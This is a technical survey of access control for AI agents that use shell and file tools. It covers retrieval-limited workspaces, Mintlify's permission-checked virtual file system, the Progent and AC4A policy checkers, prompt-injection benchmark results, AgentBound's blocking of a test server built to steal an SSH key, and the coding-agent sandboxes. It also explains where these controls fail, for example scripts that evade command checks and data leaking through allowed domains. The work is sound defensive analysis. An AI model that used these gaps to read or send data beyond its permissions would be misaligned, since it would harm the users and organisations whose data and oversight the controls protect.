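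According to both papers, the difficulty is finding the first useful document. In a follow-up with 150 questions on the full company collection, Wang and colleagues' file agent found at least one relevant document for 39.0% of the questions, compared with 71.6% for BM25. On the questions where each had found a relevant document, the file agent scored 85.9 and BM25 scored 73.8. When the same agent was given a BM25 search tool, so that it could search first and explore afterwards, it scored 69.4, compared with 36.9 with file tools alone, and used about a ninth as much text.

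| Model and source | Documents | Files or shell alone | With a search step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and colleagues | 1,144 | 87.1 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and colleagues | 511,959 | 36.9 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, Zhuang and colleagues | 100,000 | 71% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, Zhuang and colleagues | 1 million | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Zhuang and colleagues | 100,000 | 78% | 77% |
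| GPT-5.4 mini, Zhuang and colleagues | 1 million | Not tested | 81% |

Exact matching has other limits that more computing power won't remove. Salemi and colleagues found that their agent missed names because of accents and other spelling differences, and that grep returns matches in file order, not by usefulness. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports that errors from converting PDFs to text make simple word matching materially worse. Many companies keep contracts and reports as PDFs, so they may see less benefit than a benchmark of clean text suggests.

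### Search as the edge of the workspace

*From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) describes shell search over a full collection as increasingly costly and noisy as the collection grows. Several newer systems use a search service to select files, then give the agent shell access only to those. In *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026), for example, retrieval tools copy the full text of relevant documents into a local workspace, where the agent runs its commands.

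Zhuang and colleagues' system, RISE, does this with BM25. For each query the agent sends, the search tool links up to 1,000 matching files into a working directory. The tool shows the agent a preview of ten, but the agent can grep and read all of them. With GPT-5.4 mini, RISE matched the pure shell's 78% accuracy at $0.28 a question instead of $1.10. The version that scored 78% also adds a table of contents to each document. A version without one scored 77%, so the choice of files accounts for nearly all of the result.

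The researchers chose this design to save time and money, not for security, but it also reduces how much data the agent can read. By the end of an average question, the plain version's working directory held about 9,100 of the 100,195 files. When they cut the limit from 1,000 files per query to 100, the directory held about 1,330 files and accuracy was 75%. On 100 questions, neither 75% nor 77% is distinguishable from the pure shell's 78%. The agent could do about as well with access to 1.3% of the collection, which strongly supports least privilege.

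For this to work as a control, the search tool has to be the only way to bring in files. RISE is built that way, and its instructions say that the shell can't read anything outside the working directory. A company would need to enforce that limit with a sandbox or file permissions. It would also need to make the search step check the user's access rights, which RISE doesn't do. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, the search would then import only files from the 2,000 that the user may read, and a later grep could open only those files, even under a service account. The list of imported files would also show a reviewer every file that a command in that session could have opened. But RISE only adds files to the directory during a conversation, so if the user lost access to an imported document partway through, the agent could still read it.

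Combining search with a shell does not always limit which files the agent can read. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), an embedding search first writes a ranked list of up to 10,000 documents, and the agent then searches them in that order with ripgrep. With GPT-5.4 mini, this agent scored 84% and made 23.9 tool calls per question, compared with 78% and 99.1 calls for the pure shell. With a million documents, it still scored 79%. The paper measured plain RISE at 69% on its million documents, well below the 81% that Zhuang and colleagues report, perhaps because the documents it added were longer. The ranked list only guides the agent. The harness forbids listing the entire collection because that can stall for a long time, but the agent can still run ripgrep on files outside the ranked list, and some of its commands did so.

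*GrepSeek* puts the index behind the shell, hidden from the agent. Before running a search, the system looks up which of 21 million passages could contain the words in the command, and runs the command only on those. The output is the same as a full scan's, and the average search takes 0.07 seconds instead of 5.39. For these searches, the system already has a list of every passage it is about to open, which an ordinary shell log lacks. It could save that list or check it against the user's permissions with little extra work. When the index can't handle a command, the system scans the whole collection, so a company that relied on the list would have to refuse such commands or check them separately.

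## Mintlify's virtual file system: shell commands answered by a permission-checked database

Mintlify hosts documentation websites for software companies, many of which have an AI assistant that answers readers' questions. The assistant used to rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it got stuck when an answer was spread over several pages or when a reader needed exact syntax that the top results had missed. Mintlify wanted it to explore the documentation the way a coding agent explores code, with commands such as ls and grep, but starting a real machine for each reader took too long.

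The company therefore built ChromaFs, a virtual file system. The agent types shell commands and sees directories and files, but the text stays in a database, and ChromaFs translates the commands into queries. *How we built a virtual filesystem for our Assistant* (Sumesh, 2026) describes the system, which handles more than 30,000 conversations a day. Like GrepSeek, ChromaFs puts an index behind the shell. It also uses that index to enforce permissions.

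### From command to query

The agent's commands go first to just-bash, an imitation of the bash shell that the web-hosting company Vercel wrote in TypeScript. It parses each command, including its options and pipes. When a command needs a file, just-bash requests it from ChromaFs, whereas a real shell would start a program that requests it from the operating system. ChromaFs then queries Chroma, the database where Mintlify already stored every page, split into passages, for its search service.

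Chroma also stores a compressed list of the site's pages, called the path tree. Each entry has a path and two permission fields. The "isPublic" field is true if anyone may read the page, and the "groups" field lists the user groups allowed to read it. In Sumesh's example, the page on OAuth logins is public, while an internal billing page is open only to the "admin" and "billing" groups.

When a session starts, ChromaFs reads the user's session token and removes every path the user isn't allowed to read. It builds the directory tree from the remaining paths and keeps it in memory, so it can answer ls, cd and find without a database query. The agent can't see even the names of the removed pages and folders, since a name such as "Planned redundancies" can itself reveal sensitive information. ChromaFs also applies a matching filter to every later database query.

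To run cat, ChromaFs fetches all the passages of a page and joins them in order. Fetching every page this way would make a recursive grep far too slow, so ChromaFs first turns the search pattern into a database query, and Chroma returns the pages that might contain a match. ChromaFs copies those pages into a cache and rewrites the command to cover only them. Then just-bash runs its own grep on the cached text to find the exact lines. Any command that tries to create, change or delete a file gets the standard error for a read-only file system.

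In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, the tree would contain only the 2,000 that the user is allowed to read. A grep for the customer's name would fetch 12 of them and show the model 30 lines. The server can presumably read all 10,000, like the service account in that example, but here the user's token determines what the agent gets.

### Speed and cost

With a real sandbox, about nine in ten sessions were ready within 46 seconds, including the time to copy the site's files from GitHub. ChromaFs reduced this startup time to about 100 milliseconds. The agent still has to call the model for each round of commands, and Sumesh gives no figures for accuracy or the time to a finished answer.

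Sumesh estimates that real sandboxes would have cost more than $70,000 a year. The estimate assumes 850,000 conversations a month, each with one processor and 2 GiB of memory, at the prices of a sandbox provider called Daytona:

$0.0504 + 2 × $0.0162 = $0.0828 an hour

At these prices, a five-minute session costs $0.0069, and 10.2 million of them a year cost about $70,400. But the article's comparison table gives $0.0137 per conversation, which would cover almost ten minutes and bring the annual bill to about $140,000. Each figure is correct for its own session length, but confusing the two would put an estimate off by a factor of two.

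Sumesh concedes that the estimate is naive, since a production system would probably keep sandboxes ready and share them. A reader on the discussion site Hacker News argued that the real cost was about $70 a year, because a 16-core server costs less than $1,000 a year and can run 16 sessions at once. But $70 is roughly the price of running one session at a time, and Mintlify's load averages about 97 five-minute sessions at once, enough to fill just over six such servers. Three times that capacity, to cover busy hours, would cost around $19,000 a year at the reader's price. ChromaFs would still be cheaper, though Sumesh's figure of zero extra cost holds only while the existing database can handle the queries.

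The delay is the better argument for ChromaFs, because a reader with a question won't wait 46 seconds. Mintlify also considered FUSE, which lets an ordinary program supply files to a real shell. A developer who worked on ChromaFs wrote on Hacker News that FUSE was too slow and would have needed more infrastructure, and that the agent used only a few commands anyway.

### What the agent gives up

The imitation shell includes dozens of commands, among them sed, awk and the database program sqlite3, according to *just-bash*, a copy of the project's documentation in the software directory Socket. It can't run arbitrary programs. Python and JavaScript are available but off by default, because they give an attacker more to exploit. Network access is also off by default, and the download command curl doesn't exist until a developer configures it.

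This is probably a small loss for questions about documentation. Agents that analyse data or test code need more, and in Li and colleagues' small test, agents scored higher with open bash than with read and grep alone. The agent also can't save notes to a file in ChromaFs, though just-bash lets developers add a separate writable directory beside a read-only collection.

ChromaFs's version of grep may also miss matches that the real grep would find. Its first stage searches passages, so it could miss a phrase if Mintlify's software has split the line containing it between two passages. A recursive grep would also apparently skip some large API specifications, which stay in customers' own storage and are fetched only when the agent opens them with cat. In both cases the agent would see the same empty result as for a phrase that appears nowhere, so a reviewer can't take an empty result as proof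 that the documentation lacks the phrase.

The imitation shell also runs inside the application's own process. Its documentation calls it beta software, says that running without a virtual machine adds risk, and recommends Vercel's sandbox product for arbitrary programs. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model*, which covers a similar simulated shell, advises developers to add operating-system isolation when untrusted customers run hostile code, and rules out sharing one shell between agents that don't trust each other. ChromaFs lets the agent do much less than run arbitrary programs, but its server handles requests from readers of many sites, so a serious flaw in the shell could expose more than one reader's pages.

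### Where the permission check could fail

*Authentication setup*, Mintlify's guide to restricting a site, says the assistant "respects user groups". Mintlify's own code, rather than the operating system, has to apply the filter to every query, and one unfiltered query could expose a restricted page. Sumesh says the filter covers all queries after the session starts. The article's sample code for reading a page selects passages by page name alone, without a group filter or a check against the pruned tree. The published code is probably simplified, so this isn't evidence of a flaw, but outsiders can't confirm the guarantee from the article.

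ChromaFs caches the path tree so that later sessions on the same site can skip the database. This is safe if the cache holds the full tree and ChromaFs prunes a fresh copy for each user. If the cache held one user's pruned tree, the next user would inherit the first user's permissions. Grep also copies page text into a cache, and ChromaFs must check permissions before it returns that text to a different user. Sumesh explains that the caches save time but does not explain how ChromaFs enforces each user's permissions on cached data.

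Permissions can also go out of date. Mintlify receives a user's groups at login and keeps them until the session expires. Its sample code sets the session length to two weeks, and Mintlify describes typical sessions as lasting from hours to weeks. With the sample setting, an employee who left the "billing" group the day after logging in could keep reading billing pages for another 13 days. Customers can set a shorter session, but users then have to log in more often. If a customer restricts a page that used to be public, the cached tree also has to change, and Sumesh doesn't say what triggers the update.

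Some gaps come from how customers configure the site or where they keep their files:

- A site with one shared password has no groups, so every reader gets the same files. Per-user filtering needs a login system that supplies groups, which Mintlify sells on its Enterprise plan.
- Groups that a customer uses only for personalization, without requiring a login, hide pages from view but don't block their web addresses.
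- The API specifications in customers' own storage are outside Chroma, so the database filter can't cover them. Their protection depends on the pruned tree and on any check in the storage itself.
- Customers can now restrict part of a page to a group. The path tree in Sumesh's article has permissions only for whole pages, so the assistant needs another check for these parts.

A customer can test much of this with two accounts and a restricted page that contains an invented word. The permitted account asks about the word first, which should cache the page, and then the other account asks. The customer can then remove the permitted account from the group and see how long its access lasts.

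### What the site owner can review

Every read passes through ChromaFs, so it could log the user, the command and every page it fetched. Like GrepSeek, it has a list of candidate pages before a grep produces any output.

Customers get less detailed records. Mintlify's *List assistant conversations* describes an export with the question, the answer, the time, the pages cited and the page where the conversation began. The export has no field for the user, the commands or the pages that the agent opened but didn't cite. Mintlify's *Analyze assistant conversations* adds a dashboard where site owners can open full transcripts. These records suit their purpose, which is to help companies improve their documentation. But if a restricted page influenced an answer without being cited, the export wouldn't show it. Microsoft's audit record for Copilot has had omissions in the past, but it does have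 fields for the user and each item accessed.

Mintlify has since opened the virtual file system to other companies' agents, which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to agents. Mintlify lists a tool that runs shell-style commands on a site's pages, and Anthropic offers the same kind of tool on its Claude Code documentation site. In an April 2026 version of its guide, Mintlify limited MCP searches to public pages, but by August an agent could also reach protected pages after its user logged in. For these calls, a customer can supply a stable identifier for each user, which Mintlify attaches to its usage records. Sessions that began before the customer added the identifier don't have it.

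### Virtual file systems without the filter

Other companies have built similar systems, and their versions show that Mintlify added the permission check and that virtual file systems don't generally include one. *Building a really fast virtual filesystem for AI agents* (Josh, 2026) describes how the database company Upstash copied the idea. Upstash's version also uses just-bash to handle commands and a search index for grep, but the sample query selects files by workspace, with no condition for the user.

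MongoDB (2026) released a virtual file system that leaves access control, keeping customers' data separate and meeting audit requirements to the application and its storage settings. It sends searches and directory listings to a database but reads files directly from separate storage, so a developer would have to enforce permissions in both places. The search index can also lag behind the files. The file system's grep combines word search with search by meaning, so a reviewer who finds "grep" in the log can't assume the agent searched for an exact phrase.

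### Vercel's and Elastic's alternatives

Mintlify, Vercel and Elastic each recommend an approach that suits the products they sell. Vercel argues for giving the agent bash and a set of files. It says that models have learned to navigate directories from enormous amounts of code, and that vector search (search by embeddings) is imprecise when an agent needs one specific value. Vercel's *Introducing bash-tool for filesystem-based context retrieval* presents a package that keeps large documents in files, so the agent can retrieve small pieces as needed. A developer can run it on just-bash in memory, or on a real shell in an isolated virtual machine if the agent needs other programs. *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* reports that this approach cut the cost of Vercel's sales-call summaries from about $1.00 to $0.25 a call and improved their quality.

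A Vercel post on DEV Community adds that developers can open the trace and see which commands ran and which files the agent read. In a real shell, the trace does show which file `cat` read, but not which files a recursive `grep` read. The developer also has to choose which files to load, and an agent that serves many users needs a different selection for each user.

Elastic accepts a shell as a starting point but recommends dedicated search tools for queries that are repeated or require analysis. It notes that production databases already have access control and handle simultaneous changes safely, while a developer who starts from plain files would have to rebuild both features. It cites a test by Vercel and the evaluation company Braintrust, described in *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026). An agent that queried a database directly answered every question about a set of GitHub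 issues correctly, while one using just-bash answered 52.7% correctly. The gap narrowed after the testers fixed errors in the software and the answer key. The questions involved counting and linking records, which databases do well, so the test is weak evidence about how the two approaches compare for reading documentation.

ChromaFs fits Elastic's argument better than its shell interface suggests, because a database does the searching and the access control. It seems the best of the three designs for a read-only collection with many users who have different permissions, provided Mintlify's filter works as described. An agent that has to run code needs Vercel's isolated machine, with only the permitted files inside. Elastic also suggests that developers study the command logs they keep for security and build a narrow tool for each recurring query. A company could then replace the shell with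 those tools, limiting the agent's permissions to the tasks it performs.

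## Progent and AC4A: permissions limited to the task

A narrow tool can still do more than a task requires. For example, an email tool can send messages to anyone, even when the task involves only one colleague. Progent and AC4A are research systems that limit an agent's permissions to what the current task needs. Zhou and Zhang, in their November 2026 survey, divide work on agent access control into four areas: writing the policy, establishing who the agent acts for, checking its actions, and controlling where information flows. They place both systems in the third. Progent's rules apply to tool calls, while AC4A's apply to the resources those calls reach. Both suit tools with a clear purpose, but a shell is harder to limit this way because a single call can run any program.

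### Progent's rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker follows a list of rules, called a policy. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. The rule also determines whether Progent responds to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error message so that the agent can try something else. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

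In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. Once the agent has read the list and looked up the account name, the policy has four rules, slightly simplified here:

```
allow search_emails   when sender == "alice@gmail.com"
                      and subject == "TODOs for the week"
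allow read_emails     when recent == 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

The agent can post its summary, but it can't send email, because no rule covers the email-sending tool. If a prompt injection in one of the twenty emails led the agent to try, Progent would block the call.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request. A language model therefore drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. By then the model may have read untrusted text, so Progent checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

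A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update needs approval, either by a person or through a setting chosen in advance, if it allows any call that the old policy blocked. Adding the Slack and email-reading tools therefore needs approval, but limiting Slack messages to one account does not.

### Blocked attacks and completed tasks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel booking, Slack and office work, and ASB has ten other scenarios. Both measure how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its ordinary tasks.

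| Benchmark and agent's model | Progent setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Off | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | All updates approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | Off | 70.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | All updates approved automatically | 3.9% |
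| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 6.8% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | All updates approved automatically | 0.5% |

With all updates approved, GPT-4o completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. Shi and colleagues used that setting for their main results to represent a careless user. The solver's check stopped nothing in those runs, because Progent accepted every expansion the solver found. Attack rates were low because the model wrote tight policies, and most of the improvement came with the first policy, which the model wrote before it saw any untrusted text.

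The solver's guarantee matters when someone can refuse an expansion. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings, but it would have stopped the to-do task after its first step. Human review looks practical, since only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions.

These results have a large gap for an organisation worried about what its agents read. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools in every task, since agents need them to plan. The experiment therefore measured whether Progent stops harmful actions, but did not test how well it confines an agent to the right documents.

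### AC4A's permissions

A Progent condition on email recipients covers one email tool. If the agent has a second tool that sends mail, someone has to write the condition again for it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead, so one permission covers every route to it, including a website the agent operates through a browser.

The developer of an application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days. In a file system, directories contain files and other directories. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action:

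| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Year(2026)::Month(June), read | Seeing the calendar for June 2026 |
| Directory(home)::Directory(?)::File(report.txt), read | Reading any file named report.txt one folder below home |
| Flight("DL 1847"), create | Booking that flight |

When the agent calls the application, a function written by the developer converts the call and its arguments into the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. If the agent needs June and July but has permission only for June, AC4A blocks the call and shows the user that July is missing. AC4A's log records each grant and each decision, including which permission allowed a call, so a reviewer can see what the agent asked for and why it got access.

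AC4A has no way to check the developer's function. For a calendar request covering 1 January to 15 February, the function could require permission for exactly those 46 days or for all of January and February, and either would be safe. If it required permission only for January, the agent could read the February entries without the user's approval. Websites carry a similar risk. AC4A hides the parts of a page that require a permission the agent lacks, but it shows any part that nobody has mapped to a permission, whereas Progent blocks anything its rules don't cover.

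Permissions also last until the user removes them. An agent given permission to change one event on a certain date could later use that permission to delete another event on the same date.

Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A with two demonstrations. One protected the history of a tic-tac-toe game. In the other, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet to book a flight. With permission to read the calendar for June, the agent could not read July's entries or add an event on 29 June. It could not book the flight until the user granted permission for that booking, and AC4A also blocked its request for credit card details.

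The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves and report no rates for blocked attacks or completed tasks, so we can't compare AC4A with Progent on security or usefulness. The demonstrations show that AC4A enforces the permissions it is given, but not how often users would grant too much. AC4A has an optional mode, called YOLO, in which a language model grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. Sharma and Grossman recommend it only for experiments or where an audit log is enough protection.

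### When the tool is a shell

Progent and AC4A both treat a shell as one tool with one argument, the text of the command. Suppose a company wants an agent to answer questions about budgets using only the files in /data/finance. A Progent rule could allow the shell tool when the command is grep or cat and every path is in that folder. In AC4A, the developer's function could take the same command text and return "Directory(data)::Directory(finance), read".

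Either check can handle these two commands:

```
grep -r "travel" /data/finance/2026      allowed
cat /data/hr/salaries.csv                blocked
```

The checker has to work out which file each path really refers to, and it should refuse any command it can't fully parse. *CARE* (2026) describes such a checker, which rewrites each command in a standard form, uses fixed rules to look for signs of risk, and passes only the unclear cases to a language model.

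Now the agent wants quarterly totals, so it writes a short program and runs it:

```
python3 totals.py
```

The command contains no data path. The checker could read totals.py, but a program can take its paths from another file or build them as it runs, and no checker can determine in advance what every program will do. If the rule permits Python, the script can read every file the agent's account can open, including the salaries.

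This rule breaks Zhou and Zhang's general condition that enforcement must allow only what the user-approved policy allows. In their example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the system turns that permission into a credential for sending mail, the mail server can check the credential correctly and still deliver to Bob. In the finance case, the policy covers one folder, but the rule that implements it covers one program, so the folder restriction is not enforced.

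Zheng, Wu and colleagues measured how many violations such checks miss in *ActPlane* (2026). They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects, such as a requirement to run tests before saving a change to the project's history. For each rule, they generated two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it, one directly through a tool call and two indirectly, for example through a script. Three systems that judge tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the 114 violations. ActPlane, which checks process, file and network operations inside the Linux kernel, detected 77.2%.

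The size of that gap depends on the mix of violations, since the systems performed about equally on the direct ones. ActPlane also wrongly stopped 18 of the 76 sequences that obeyed the rules. The other three wrongly stopped 24 to 28, but even at ActPlane's rate of about a quarter, a team would probably switch the rules off. Most of ActPlane's errors came from rules that a language model had translated too broadly from the projects' instructions. After the model revised its rules using the missed violations, detection rose to 94.7%, but this was on the same test sequences, so detection could be lower on new violations.

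### Confining the process

For the finance folder, the company can avoid analysing commands by running the shell in an environment that contains /data/finance and no other company data. The same limit then applies to grep, cat and the Python script, because the operating system enforces it whenever any of them tries to open a file.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of confinement to servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Many of these servers run on the user's machine with all the user's rights. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making network connections. The user approves particular folders and addresses, and AgentBound runs the server in a container that blocks everything else.

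Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound with a server they had written to steal an SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. When AgentBound blocked the network, the server could still read the key but couldn't send it. When AgentBound also blocked the file, the server couldn't read the key. Blocking only the network would suit an agent that needs to work with a secret but has no reason to share it.

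AgentBound was also tested on malicious servers from two public collections. It blocked all nine attacks that needed access outside the permitted set, but it could not stop attacks that stayed within a server's permissions. For example, a container that allows connections to a mail service can't distinguish a message to Alice from one to Bob. Progent can, because it checks the arguments of the tool call, which include the recipient. A company that uses both kinds of tool therefore needs both container permissions and argument checks.

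Containers added a few hundred milliseconds to server startup and less than one millisecond to an average operation. Writing the manifests takes more effort, so Bühler and colleagues had a language model draft them from each server's code. On 48 servers, the drafts agreed with manifests written by people on 96.5% of individual entries, but only 28 drafts matched completely. Most errors were missing permissions, which would stop a server from working but not expose data.

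AgentBound confines only servers that use the protocol. Progent has the same limitation when a user adds it as a proxy without changing the agent's code. A shell built into the harness needs its own sandbox, which coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex supply.

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes guardrails for a shell that takes requests in plain English, mostly to deal with honest mistakes. A request to "delete all log files" doesn't specify whether to include subfolders or hidden files, and the user may not notice a wrong guess until much later. NaSh would have the model write a script, which the user can inspect and run again. The sandbox would save the old version of every file the script changes, so the user could undo one command long afterwards without undoing everything since. It would also list each file the script had added, changed or deleted.

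These ideas, which Gyawali and colleagues haven't tested, would make an agent's changes much easier to review but would do little for reads. A grep that opened 10,000 files would produce an empty list of changes. Undo can't retrieve data that has already left the machine, so NaSh would keep the network closed until the user opened it for a particular command. That choice is all or nothing, so Gyawali and colleagues suggest adding finer control by tracing which local files contributed to each outgoing request.

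### Labels that follow the data

That suggestion is a form of information-flow control, the fourth area in Zhou and Zhang's survey. The system labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. Labels can record who may see the data (confidentiality) and which sources influenced it (integrity). Under one rule in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), an agent may send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it.

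A yes-or-no access check can't separate permission to read data from permission to send it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software. The agent has to read the key, but the key should go only to the upload service. A label can allow the read and still restrict where the key is sent.

ActPlane applies labels to processes, files and network addresses, so it can follow data through a script without anyone having to read the script. One of the projects that Zheng and colleagues studied has the rule "Data read from .env must not reach the network." A .env file often holds passwords and keys. When a process opens the file, the process acquires the file's label and passes that label to any process it starts and any file it writes. If one of those processes later tries to connect to an outside address,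 the kernel blocks the connection. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, 32 rules slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9%.

Someone still has to label the data correctly. If the labels contain mistakes like those the language models made in Thornton and colleagues' test, label tracking would spread the mistakes to everything derived from the documents.

### One label for 10,000 files

Labels become much less useful when a command reads a lot at once. In the earlier service-account example, one grep opened all 10,000 files and printed 150 lines from 60 of them. Suppose 9,999 of the files carry the label "internal" and one carries the stricter label "board only". If the system tracks labels by process, grep acquires the label of every file it opens, and its output gets

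label(output) = label(file 1) ⊔ label(file 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(file 10,000)

where ⊔ means the stricter of two labels. The result is "board only", even if none of the 150 lines came from the board's file. The agent can no longer send any of them to a colleague outside the board.

The outcome can be worse when labels list the permitted readers, because the output may go only to people on every list. If the command opened one file reserved for the legal department and another for human resources, and no one belongs to both, no one is allowed to receive the output.

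A system could instead label the output according to the 60 files that supplied the lines. That would usually be more practical, but it leaks a little information. If the search prints nothing from the board's file, the reader learns that the customer's name doesn't appear there. This hardly matters for a routine search, but it could matter a great deal if someone searched for the name of a company that the board might be planning to buy.

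The harness can avoid much of the problem by running a separate grep for each label and keeping the outputs apart. In this example it would need two searches, and only the output of the second would carry the "board only" label. A search step like the one in RISE would also help, since the agent would open fewer files. Copilot's Word drafts inherit labels in a similar way, but usually from only a few documents.

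The outputs mix again once the model reads them. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), nobody can yet track which parts of a model's input affected which parts of its answer, so the system has to assume the answer carries every input label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a single "current label" that summarises everything a computation has read so far. An agent that reads one board document early in a session would carry that document's restriction through the rest of its work.

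The research systems CaMeL and FIDES reduce the problem by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. This is difficult for a shell agent, which often chooses its next command based on the output of the last one, as in Li and colleagues' football example.

Dividing work among several agents also helps. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 9,000 tasks, each a set of tool calls spread over several agents. The share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one fell when they used more agents, and also when they gave the sensitive tools to only a few agents. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and twenty have 190.

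Even when agents communicated only where the task required it, labels spread to calls that had not introduced them. The simulation used no language models and counted calls that a policy might block, so it doesn't show how many real tasks would fail. But the problem doesn't depend on those details, because labels in this scheme only become stricter.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. In the finance example, the head of finance could approve the release of a quarterly total while the invoices behind it kept their label. In ActPlane, whoever wrote a rule can relax it, but an agent can't relax a rule it inherited. Whoever approves the release also has to know what went into the total, which requires a record of the files the script opened.

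## Claude Code and Codex: a shell on the developer's own machine

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, usually run on a developer's own computer. Gyorffy's *Your coding agent has your keys* explains that an agent run this way inherits the developer's user ID. Without further limits, its commands can read anything the developer can.

That usually includes much more than source code. Suppose a developer is working on an online shop in the folder ~/shop. Her home directory also holds an SSH key for the company's servers, a file of cloud passwords and a salary spreadsheet she downloaded. She owns these files, so ordinary file permissions don't keep the agent out of them.

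Both companies supply a sandbox that the operating system enforces, and an approval step for commands that need more than the sandbox allows. A second model now often decides whether to approve these commands. These controls restrict the agent's changes and network connections much more tightly than its reads.

### Default settings

The table compares the sandbox that Anthropic documents for Claude Code with the one in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

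| | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Codex in its standard workspace mode |
|---|---|---|
| Is it on by default? | No | Yes |
| What can commands read? | The whole computer, except certain denied directories | Files across the computer |
| What can they write? | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds | The workspace and temporary folders |
| What can they connect to? | Approved domains, from a list that starts empty | Nothing |
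| What if the sandbox can't work? | Claude Code runs the command without it | Codex refuses to run the command |

In the example, the agent can't change the salary spreadsheet under either sandbox, but a recursive grep of the home directory would open it, along with the SSH key and the cloud passwords. The harness would then send any matching lines to the model, which normally runs on the provider's servers. The sandbox's network limit doesn't cover that transfer because the harness runs outside the sandbox.

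Open reading is useful because building software requires compilers, libraries and settings from all over the disk, but both products can be made much stricter. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a sample profile that denies all reads except in the workspace and a minimal set of paths that common tools need. Claude Code has a setting that blocks reads of the home directory and other places where users keep files, except for the working folders. Neither would probably hinder work on the online shop much, so strict reading would be a better default than open reading.

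A developer can block a folder in Claude Code with a sandbox setting or a permission rule. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files. If she denies ~/Documents only in the sandbox settings, cat can't open a spreadsheet there, but the built-in tool still can. A permission rule against reading the folder blocks both, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox. Neither Claude Code's sandbox nor Codex's covers MCP servers, which need their own controls.

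### How the operating system enforces the limits

On a Mac, both products use Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the system. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own restricted view of the file system. Codex also uses seccomp, which filters the requests that programs make to the kernel.

As in the finance-folder example, the limits also apply to any program a command starts. If one of the shop's tests runs a Python script that tries to save a file in ~/Documents, the operating system blocks the write.

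Both tools also protect some files inside the writable folder. Codex keeps its own settings folder and the project's .git directory read-only. Claude Code blocks changes to its settings files and to several other files that programs load automatically, because a command that edited them might gain more access.

Codex has a native Windows sandbox, whose stronger version uses separate low-privilege accounts and firewall rules. Claude Code has none, so Windows developers who want one need to run it inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux layer, or in a container. On Linux, if a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Codex refuses to run the command, which is safer because a developer who believes she has a sandbox may take risks she would otherwise avoid. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in the home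 directory and checking that it fails.

### The network proxy

Claude Code gives sandboxed commands no direct route to the network. When the agent runs curl to download a package, settings in the command's environment direct the request to a proxy, a program on the same computer that forwards traffic. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the requested hostname against the allowlist. If the host isn't on the list, the developer or a reviewing model decides whether to allow the request. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect.

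Codex has a similar proxy, which is off by default. This makes no difference while the network is off, but if the developer turns on the network without also turning on the proxy, commands can connect to any outside address. OpenAI has a stricter policy for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

A domain list controls where traffic goes, but Claude Code's proxy doesn't normally inspect encrypted content. Anthropic warns that a broad entry such as github.com can let data leave through a permitted connection, and that code in the sandbox may sometimes reach hosts outside the list. A company that handles sensitive data would need its own proxy to inspect the traffic.

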